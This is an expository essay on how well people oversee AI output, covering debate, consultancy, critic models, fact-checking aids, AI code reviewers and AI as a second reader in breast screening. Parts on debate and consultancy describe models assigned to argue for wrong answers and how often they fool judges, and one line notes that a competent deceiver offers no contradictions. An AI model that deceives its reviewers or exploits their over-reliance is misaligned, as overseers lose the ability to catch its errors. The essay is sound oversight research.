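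In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine an extreme method called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust involves no oversight, but it would be more accurate than any method in which a weak judge sometimes overrules a strong model, because today's models are right so often.

### Two experiments with a model that is right three times in four

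Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or the invented language Lojban.

In the first experiment, researchers gave each of 192 online participants four questions, selected so that GPT-3.5 answered exactly three correctly when asked directly. Participants gave their own answer and a probability, then questioned the model, spending about seven minutes in total on each question. Half of the participants first read machine-written arguments for both answers.

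People got 55% right before talking to the model. Afterwards, those who had only talked to it got 69% right, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had also read the arguments got 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues also looked at what happened when the model's direct answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants faced one such question, and 72 (38%) got it right, below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of the model's 192 errors, the participant caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer from its replies. Judging by their overall accuracy of 71%, participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which lowered their accuracy more than correcting its errors raised it.

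Looking for contradictions may also stop working. A model that is consistently mistaken, or that deceives competently, won't offer any.

The second experiment gave people more time and access to other sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain worked through 48 questions at $17.50 each. For every question they followed the same steps:

1. They stated how likely each answer was to be right.
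2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final probability.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People without the research suggestions got 74% right, and people with them got 73%. After about 16 hours of research each, the average participant was no more accurate than someone who had accepted every GPT-4 answer unread.

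The researchers recruited participants in two waves. In the first, people with the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than people without them. In the second, the researchers added a $15 bonus for right answers and changed some instructions, and the gap disappeared. The second wave had fewer participants, though, and may have been too small to detect a slight difference.

### More confident after checking

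People became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers when they read them, and more confident still after doing their own research. Recchia and colleagues attribute the second increase to confirmation bias. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

That reasoning has some merit, because a search that finds nothing against an answer is a reason to trust it more. But good research should lower a person's *average* confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so a reader starts with 75% confidence in each. Research exposes 10 of the wrong answers and casts no doubt on the right ones. Of the 90 answers that survive, 75 are right, so the reader's confidence in them should rise to 83%. But the reader's average confidence in the 25 wrong answers falls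 from 75% to 50%, because it is 83% for the 15 that survive and zero for the 10 that the research exposed.

In the experiment, it rose instead. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have treated weak support as confirmation. A less worrying possible explanation is that participants at first trusted GPT-4 less than its record justified, and their trust later caught up.

Another ten people answered the questions by searching the web without any AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone among the 106 people in the main experiment, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to draw firm conclusions, but the draft may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones.

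Both experiments have limits. The models date from 2023, every question had two options, and laypeople were judging specialist answers. Experts also thought only 39% of the research suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An expert reviewer, or a layperson with better guidance, might do much better.

### Consultancy and debate

Other experiments use an expert who may argue for the wrong answer. In **consultancy**, one expert, human or machine, argues for an answer, and a judge who knows less asks questions and then decides. The researchers assign the expert the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In **open consultancy**, the expert argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. **Debate** adds an equally able opponent who argues for the other answer. It relies on the assumption that lying is harder than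 refuting a lie.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy setup. Draft-first review has the same structure, since nobody argues against the draft.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with consultancy using QuALITY stories that the experts could read but the judges could not. Judges saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Most of the human experts came from New York University's debating team, and GPT-4 played the expert in other sessions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, they generated 16 arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judges in this table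 were all people:

| Experts | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Without any expert, Khan's judges got 60% right.

Debate improves most on consultancy when the consultant is good at deceiving people. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so a debating opponent would have had little to correct. In about half of the errors after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant that a debating opponent could have quoted. Khan and colleagues found a related pattern with a model as judge. The judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

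Hiding the story from the judge probably makes debate look more useful than it would be in many reviews. Debate helps partly because debaters show the judge passages the judge could not otherwise see, whereas someone reviewing code or a transcription can usually open the source. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker language models, not people, as judges on nine tasks, including several in mathematics, coding and logic where nothing was hidden. Debate still beat consultancy, but where nothing was hidden it gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

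### What changes when the model is usually right

In ordinary consultancy, the consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it gets 50% right. Judges know this and have good reason to be suspicious. Always trusting the GPT-4 answers in Recchia's second experiment would have scored 75%. Ordinary consultancy therefore removes the main reason people defer to a model, which is that the model is usually right.

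The same warning sign also means less when the model has a good record. Suppose a sign is three times as likely to appear when an answer is wrong as when it is right. If the consultant is right half the time, the sign lowers the chance that the answer is right to 25%, and the judge should reject it. If the model is right 95% of the time, the chance falls only to 86%, and the judge should accept it. In the second case, a judge who notices the sign and reasons perfectly will still accept a wrong answer, even though the same judge would score well at catching errors in a consultancy experiment.

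An assigned consultant also has to defend false answers to easy questions, while a model that chooses its own answer errs mainly on hard ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why their judges did worse on wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its answer, wrong answers convinced the judges about as easily as right ones. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also accepted fewer of the right ones.

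A draft may influence reviewers even if they haven't seen it. Recchia and colleagues note that someone checking whether a powerful model is safe may already know, or guess, that the model will claim it is. If the model has been right about most other things, the reviewer may be inclined to believe it before the evaluation starts.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a method rewards honesty, so that a model's good record can't inflate the result. Let *p*ₜ be the probability the judge gives the right answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*ᶠ the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for that instead. The measure is

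log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᶠ

If the judge believes the honest model with 80% probability and the dishonest one with 60%, the difference in natural log probability is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both 100%, so OpenTrust scores zero however truthful the model is. To calculate the difference, researchers need a model to argue for wrong answers on request, and the result depends on how well it argues.

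### Experiments with prior beliefs and newer models

The judges in Michael's experiment began with almost no opinion about the stories, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test debate against strong existing views or confirmation bias. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test of debate on COVID-19 claims, with judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate.

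In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as both debater and consultant. Their 507 participants judged statements on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants chose an answer before and after the debate or consultancy.

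Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain. People who questioned a consultant became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

The debate group's gain is weak evidence that debate helps. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have tended to rise even if people had learned nothing and guessed again. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, and at that size 58% is not reliably better than guessing. In two other groups, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54% after people read debates but before they discussed them. Neither rise was significant on its own, but they make a real benefit more likely. Pooling several judges' answers and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65%.

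Carro and colleagues assigned their consultant a side to argue, so their experiment does not show how people handle a strong model that is nearly always right. When Recchia and colleagues published, they knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared AI judges' decisions with and without a critic. Models solved programming and logic problems and argued for their own solutions, while weaker models judged whether the solutions were right. Adding a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution, helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and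 when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them.

People may respond to debates differently from model judges. In Carro's experiment, human judges became more accurate after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The model already answered most questions correctly, so a debate could mislead it on more questions than it could help with.

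## Do critiques and evidence work better than a finished answer?

Some of the AI judges in Elasky's experiment approved fewer wrong solutions after a critic commented on them. A critic might help human reviewers too, because it points out possible faults instead of giving them an answer to approve.

A machine can give a reviewer four kinds of help. On the emissions screen, a verdict would be that 869 is correct. An explanation would add a reason, for example that 869 appears in the Scope 3 row. A critique would list possible mistakes, such as a wrong unit. Evidence would be the relevant rows of the table, with no opinion on the figure.

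A verdict, an explanation, a list of faults and a selection of evidence could each anchor the reviewer in a different way. A verdict gives the reviewer an answer to accept. An explanation also supplies facts that fit the verdict, and under selective accessibility, an anchor influences judgment through such facts. A list of faults prompts reviewers to look for mistakes, but perhaps only the ones listed. If it mentions only the unit, a reviewer may confirm that the figure is in tonnes and never read the column heading. Evidence leaves the conclusion open, but showing only the cell containing 869 is almost the same as giving a verdict.

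### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Paid labellers then wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. In half of the reviews, the model supplied up to eight critiques, which the labeller could adopt with a click.

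With the critiques, labellers reported about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. But labellers who accepted every critique would also report more faults, so the researchers needed faults they knew were real. They had some labellers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

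The writers of the misleading summaries also judged which criticisms were valid. About the same share were valid with the critiques (71%) as without them (73%), but there were more criticisms overall. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones, calculated from these figures, rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

Labellers found a certain number of faults when working alone, and they adopted about that many of the model's critiques when given help. Their total rose by only half, so they must have written about half as many criticisms themselves as they would have without help. They may have searched just as hard, because the model's critiques already included some of what they would have written.

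The model could sometimes identify a bad summary without being able to write a critique that named the fault. Larger models wrote better critiques, but this gap showed no clear sign of closing.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-4 for criticising code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which ones had found the bugs because they knew where the bugs were. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique the contractors rated highly.

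Human reviewers caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think they caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. Reviewers also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular software library.

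A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. OpenAI could adjust this balance. The system generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *λ* × number of passages criticised

Raising *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

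When contractors worked with CriticGPT, its comments were already in the review form, so they were still doing draft-first review, with a critique as the draft. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The finished reviews were much more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the reviews contractors wrote alone. So the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms.

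OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low.

This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If it reported problems in a quarter of all answers, it would have exposed serious problems in 6% of all answers, which is no more than second reviewers found unaided. Some people may also have lowered a rating because they believed a mistaken critique.

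### Developers looked where the list pointed

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how a list of faults affects a reviewer's own search. Twenty-nine developers reviewed small programs with planted faults, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. They wrote a third of the 72 reviews from scratch and based another third on a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted faults, which they believed a machine had compiled.

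| | No list | ChatGPT's list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review, of any kind | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that drew comments | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |

ChatGPT's list contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who had the list found 50%. If ChatGPT's misses were unrelated to the developers' own, a developer who searched as well as before and also used the list would have missed only about 50% × 58% = 29% of the faults and found 71%. So either ChatGPT mostly listed faults that the developers would have found anyway, or the list made them search less.

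The lines developers commented on suggest that those with ChatGPT's list searched less widely than those without one. Developers without a list looked in different places from one another, while those with the list mostly kept to the lines it mentioned. They kept 89% of its points on average, and the extra issues in their reviews were mostly minor.

The reviews that started from a list took longer on average, although the difference could be due to chance. Even developers with a complete list had to read each point and check it against the code.

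Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see the automated review, but they did not test this order. Reviewers who form their own answer first could still dismiss a correct warning they see afterward, as the veterinary radiologists may have done.

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. Such a list is a useful addition to a human review but a poor guide to where reviewers should look. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better critic would miss fewer issues. Those it still missed would matter more if reviewers stopped looking beyond its list.

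Newer AI critics can also direct reviewers to the wrong part of the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which AI models reviewed short functions with one planted bug each. Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that required specialist knowledge to recognise, detection ranged from 0 to 100%. One function used the wrong method of interpolation (estimating a value between two known ones). All five AI reviews questioned an assumption about sorting instead, then declared the code correct. A human reviewer who trusted them would check only the sorting.

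### Explanations and source passages

Fact-checking allows a direct comparison between explanations and evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, while others saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of claims.

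| Share of claims judged correctly | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were almost as accurate overall with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and they spent one minute per claim with explanations compared with two and a half with passages. But with explanations they caught 35% of ChatGPT's errors, fewer than with no help.

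Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT. People who had both spent as long as those who had only the passages, but they seem to have caught fewer of ChatGPT's errors. Showing people arguments for both sides, a simple form of debate, removed the over-reliance but also much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right.

If only overall accuracy matters, the case for showing explanations instead of passages gets stronger as models improve. People's accuracy was 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong, so the two would give equal overall accuracy if about 30% of its verdicts were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would miss about two-thirds of the model's errors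 with explanations, compared with fewer than half with passages.

When people correctly rejected an explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, a clue that better models may not provide.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested the parts of an explanation separately. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and less accurate than people. Nine groups each saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output, and a tenth worked unaided.

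The only selection that significantly improved overall accuracy consisted of search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict shown with a confidence score also misled raters. A bare verdict had no statistically significant effect on raters' accuracy when it was wrong, which hints that a wrong verdict does little harm unless people have some reason to believe it.

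The quotations also helped when people checked only some of the sentences. The researchers accepted the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and sent the other sentences to people. Accuracy was 87.7% for the fact-checker alone, 89.3% with unaided people, and 91.3% when people had the quotations.

In a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained more practice, quotations no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. A team would therefore have to keep testing such a tool as its reviewers improve.

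Evidence also has to be specific to be useful. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference in this experiment, and neither did the research suggestions that Recchia and colleagues gave to people checking GPT-4's answers.

### Offering several answers

If seeing one answer anchors people, showing them several might lead them to compare the answers instead. Shi and colleagues tested this on safety-related tasks, such as spotting dangerous plans and lying models. Raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, and raters did not know which one the model preferred.

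On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' most common answer was right 36.7% of the time without Sonnet's suggestions but only 20.6% with them. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the suggestions. People's accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. These comparisons are not from a randomised trial, and "wrong" refers to a separate answer from Sonnet, which may differ from its suggestions.

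When the right answer was among the candidates but was not Sonnet's first choice, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one in a test on lying models, and 16% in a test on values. They would have done better by choosing at random. The raters never saw Sonnet's ranking, so they couldn't have been deferring to it. The wrong answer probably came with a more convincing rationale, or appealed to raters for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it highly.

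### AI code reviewers in daily use

Companies now use AI critics on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer as a response to the growing amount of AI-written code. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer checks every internal pull request and gets positive reactions from developers over 80% of the time. It also works much better when it can read the whole codebase than when it sees only the changed lines, whereas CriticGPT was tested only on short pieces of code.

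OpenAI tuned its GPT-5 Codex code reviewer to raise few false alarms, even if it misses more bugs. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted its own AI reviewer. A person still has to approve the code. According to InfoQ (2026), on changes of more than 1,000 lines, the tool reported problems 84% of the time, averaging 7.5 per change, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

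These are good signs that the comments are useful, but they don't show how many bugs the tool and the engineers both missed. An engineer may also ignore a wrong comment without marking it as incorrect. Trębacz names over-reliance by developers as a new risk. Measuring it would require comparing how many bugs people find with and without the tool, as Tufano and colleagues did.

How a tool presents its help affects the time reviewers spend. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these fixes, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes so that reviewers had to click to see them.

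AI critics can also examine material that people usually skip, but people may not be able to check the resulting criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' analysis code, which one said a human reviewer would not open. But one scientist thought a criticism was right without having read all of the code, and another used Claude Code to check.

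### Can critics name the right fault?

A critic that correctly calls an answer flawed but names the wrong fault can still mislead a reviewer, who may check the named fault, find nothing wrong and approve the answer. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built five sets of long solutions in which experts had marked and described the errors, then scored models separately on whether they recognised flawed reasoning and whether they identified the actual error. The table gives the second score.

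| Type of flawed reasoning | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| US contract and evidence law | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about code with a wrong conclusion | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with a right conclusion | 40% | 26% |

The medical exam comparison used a single clinician, so it probably understates what a panel could do. A language model judged whether each description of an error matched the expert's, which may have favoured some ways of describing errors. The tested models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably better.

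On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions but worse at identifying the error. When an argument reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, both models and experts usually fail to identify what is wrong with it (last row of the table). This is the most worrying result for anyone who reviews reports, because the same reasoning could produce a wrong conclusion next time.

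### Which kinds of help raised detection

Fault lists raised detection most clearly. They helped people find planted flaws in summaries and bugs in code, where a reviewer can check each place named. But incomplete lists did not help Tufano's developers find more of the planted faults. In fact-checking, passages and quotations improved accuracy mainly on items the machine got right, and any increase in the number of errors people caught was too small to establish. Verdicts with explanations lowered detection in fact-checking, as did candidate answers in Shi's safety-related tasks.

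Candidate answers may do less harm when the model is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on questions where it had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's alone. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

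Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into smaller ones and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search, though each result comes from at most 30 questions. The method made no difference on three tests of detecting deception, which had only about ten questions each. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

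## Can a machine be one of two independent readers?

Critiques and quotations can still steer a reviewer who sees them before looking at the material. An organisation can avoid this by hiding all machine output from the reviewer. On the emissions screen, the AI would read the table and record 869, and a person who had not seen that figure would read the same table and record 533. A computer would compare the two. The organisation would accept the figure if they matched, but since they differ, an arbitrator would look at the table and decide. This is the two-way system of the 1970 censuses with a machine in place of one clerk.

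The machine's answer can't anchor a person who never sees it, but how well the design works depends on how often the two readers make the same mistake.

### How often both readers are wrong

Suppose each reader is wrong with probability *p*. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability *p*². In practice errors tend to fall on the same items, because a smudged figure is hard for everyone. The correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two readers always fail on the same items:

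*r* = [P(both wrong) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

If each reader gets 4% of items wrong, both are wrong on 0.16% of items when *r* is 0 and on 1.3% when *r* is 0.3, about eight times as many.

Readers who never communicate can still make correlated errors. Suppose 90% of items are easy and each reader gets 1% of those wrong, while the other 10% are hard and each reader gets 31% of those wrong. Each reader's overall error rate is again 4%. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both readers are wrong on about 1% of all items, and *r* is about 0.2.

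The next table shows the formula's results for a yes-or-no question if arbitrators settle 80% of disagreements correctly, the rate Harris assumed for medical coders.

| Share of all items | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody looks again | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Readers disagree | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| Arbitrator chooses the wrong answer | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Total wrong at the end | 1.7% | 2.4% |

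When errors are correlated, the readers disagree less often, so the work looks better and needs less arbitration even though more errors get through. Independent reading isn't necessarily better than draft-first review. If a reviewer saw the same machine's answers, corrected half of the errors and introduced none, 2% of the final answers would be wrong, a lower rate than in the right-hand column.

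Using a machine as one of the two readers is more promising when there are many possible answers, because errors go unnoticed only when both readers give the same wrong answer. If the correct answer is 533 and the AI enters 869 while the person misreads it as 553, both are wrong, but the arbitrator still sees the case because their answers differ. If only a quarter of the joint errors match, the 1.3% falls to about 0.3%.

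### reCAPTCHA

In 2008, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, described a system that combined machine and human readings of old books and newspapers. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, usually by asking visitors to type distorted text. reCAPTCHA used words from scanned pages for this test:

1. Two text-recognition programs read each page separately. The system accepted a word if they agreed on it and it was in an English dictionary.
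2. Website visitors saw an image of each remaining word beside a second word whose answer the system already had. Their reading counted only if they got the second word right.
3. Each person's reading was worth one vote and each program's reading half a vote. The system accepted a reading once it had at least 2.5 votes.

Two people could therefore settle a word if they agreed with each other and with one of the programs. If neither program had the same reading, it took three people. Two people were enough for 68% of the words.

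This design was blind, because visitors never saw what the programs had guessed. In a sample of 24,080 words from the *New York Times*, the system got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for one of the programs alone. The system made 216 errors, while the professional transcriptions that the researchers used for comparison originally contained 189.

The two programs tended to be wrong on the same words. Both were wrong on 7.3% of words. If the second was about as accurate as the first, independent errors would have coincided on only 2.7%, and *r* was about 0.33. Yet only 0.26% of the words that the system accepted without asking anyone were wrong. When both programs were wrong, they must nearly always have produced different readings or something that wasn't in the dictionary. A dictionary would catch fewer of a modern language model's mistakes, because they are usually real words.

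Many of the remaining errors came from how the programs divided the page into words. Sometimes both missed a word completely, so no visitor saw it.

### AI as the second reader of mammograms

In breast screening, a reader either recalls a woman for further tests or doesn't, so two readers who are both wrong always agree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied what happens when an AI replaces one of the two human readers. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women in London and paired the first radiologist's original decision with that of a Google AI. The radiologists had decided years earlier, so the AI could not have influenced them.

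Pairs drawn from 22 specialists then arbitrated. This stage was not blind, because the AI's marks appeared on the images and the human decisions appeared on paper.

After arbitration, the person and the AI together found 49.2% of the cancers, compared with 48.0% for two people, and caused about as many false alarms. The shares are low because the researchers also counted cancers that were found up to 39 months later. The number of human readings fell by half, but the number of arbitrations rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the total time fell by about 40%.

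The AI had seemed likely to find cancers earlier. Among 371 women whose cancers came to light only after the original screening, these are the approximate numbers flagged, calculated from the published percentages:

| | Two people | Person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reader flagged the mammogram | 51 | 124 |
| The arbitrators recalled the woman | 21 | 31 |

Most of the AI's advantage disappeared at arbitration. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged, a count that includes cancers found at the original screening.

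The arbitrators often had good reason to overrule the AI. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked at the marked spot and saw nothing suspicious was right about that spot. In another 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. The arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Accepting all of the AI's flags would have caused about 25 more unnecessary recalls for each of the 93 cancers, and for many of the women with cancer, the follow-up tests would have started in the wrong place.

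A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD suggests that arbitrators may also be too sceptical of machines. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Any flag sent the case to a group discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of flagged women whom the group then recalled:

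| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled |
|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% |
| All three | 82.6% |

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that women the group recalled because of the AI were more likely to have cancer than women it recalled because of a radiologist. A low recall rate for the AI's flags would be sensible if they were usually wrong, but this result suggests that the group demanded stronger evidence before acting on them. If so, it probably dismissed some cancers that it would have followed up if a radiologist had flagged them. This isn't proof, since the women the group recalled may have differed a lot from those it dismissed.

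Hiding which reader was the machine might not solve this. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, including six where they had not been told that the marks came from an AI. Readers also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they were told the source of the marks (19.1%) than when they weren't (13.6%). All of these readers could see the first reader's marks, so this was draft-first review, and arbitrators who compare two opinions may behave differently.

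Arbitrators may also have information that the AI lacks. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI in a live screening service flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. Finding out how many cancers they dismissed would require years of follow-up on the women they did not recall.

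### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for AI in breast screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which was not blind. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists also used the AI to help them find cancers.

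With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports. More detections are not necessarily a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are those that come to light between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results:

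| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
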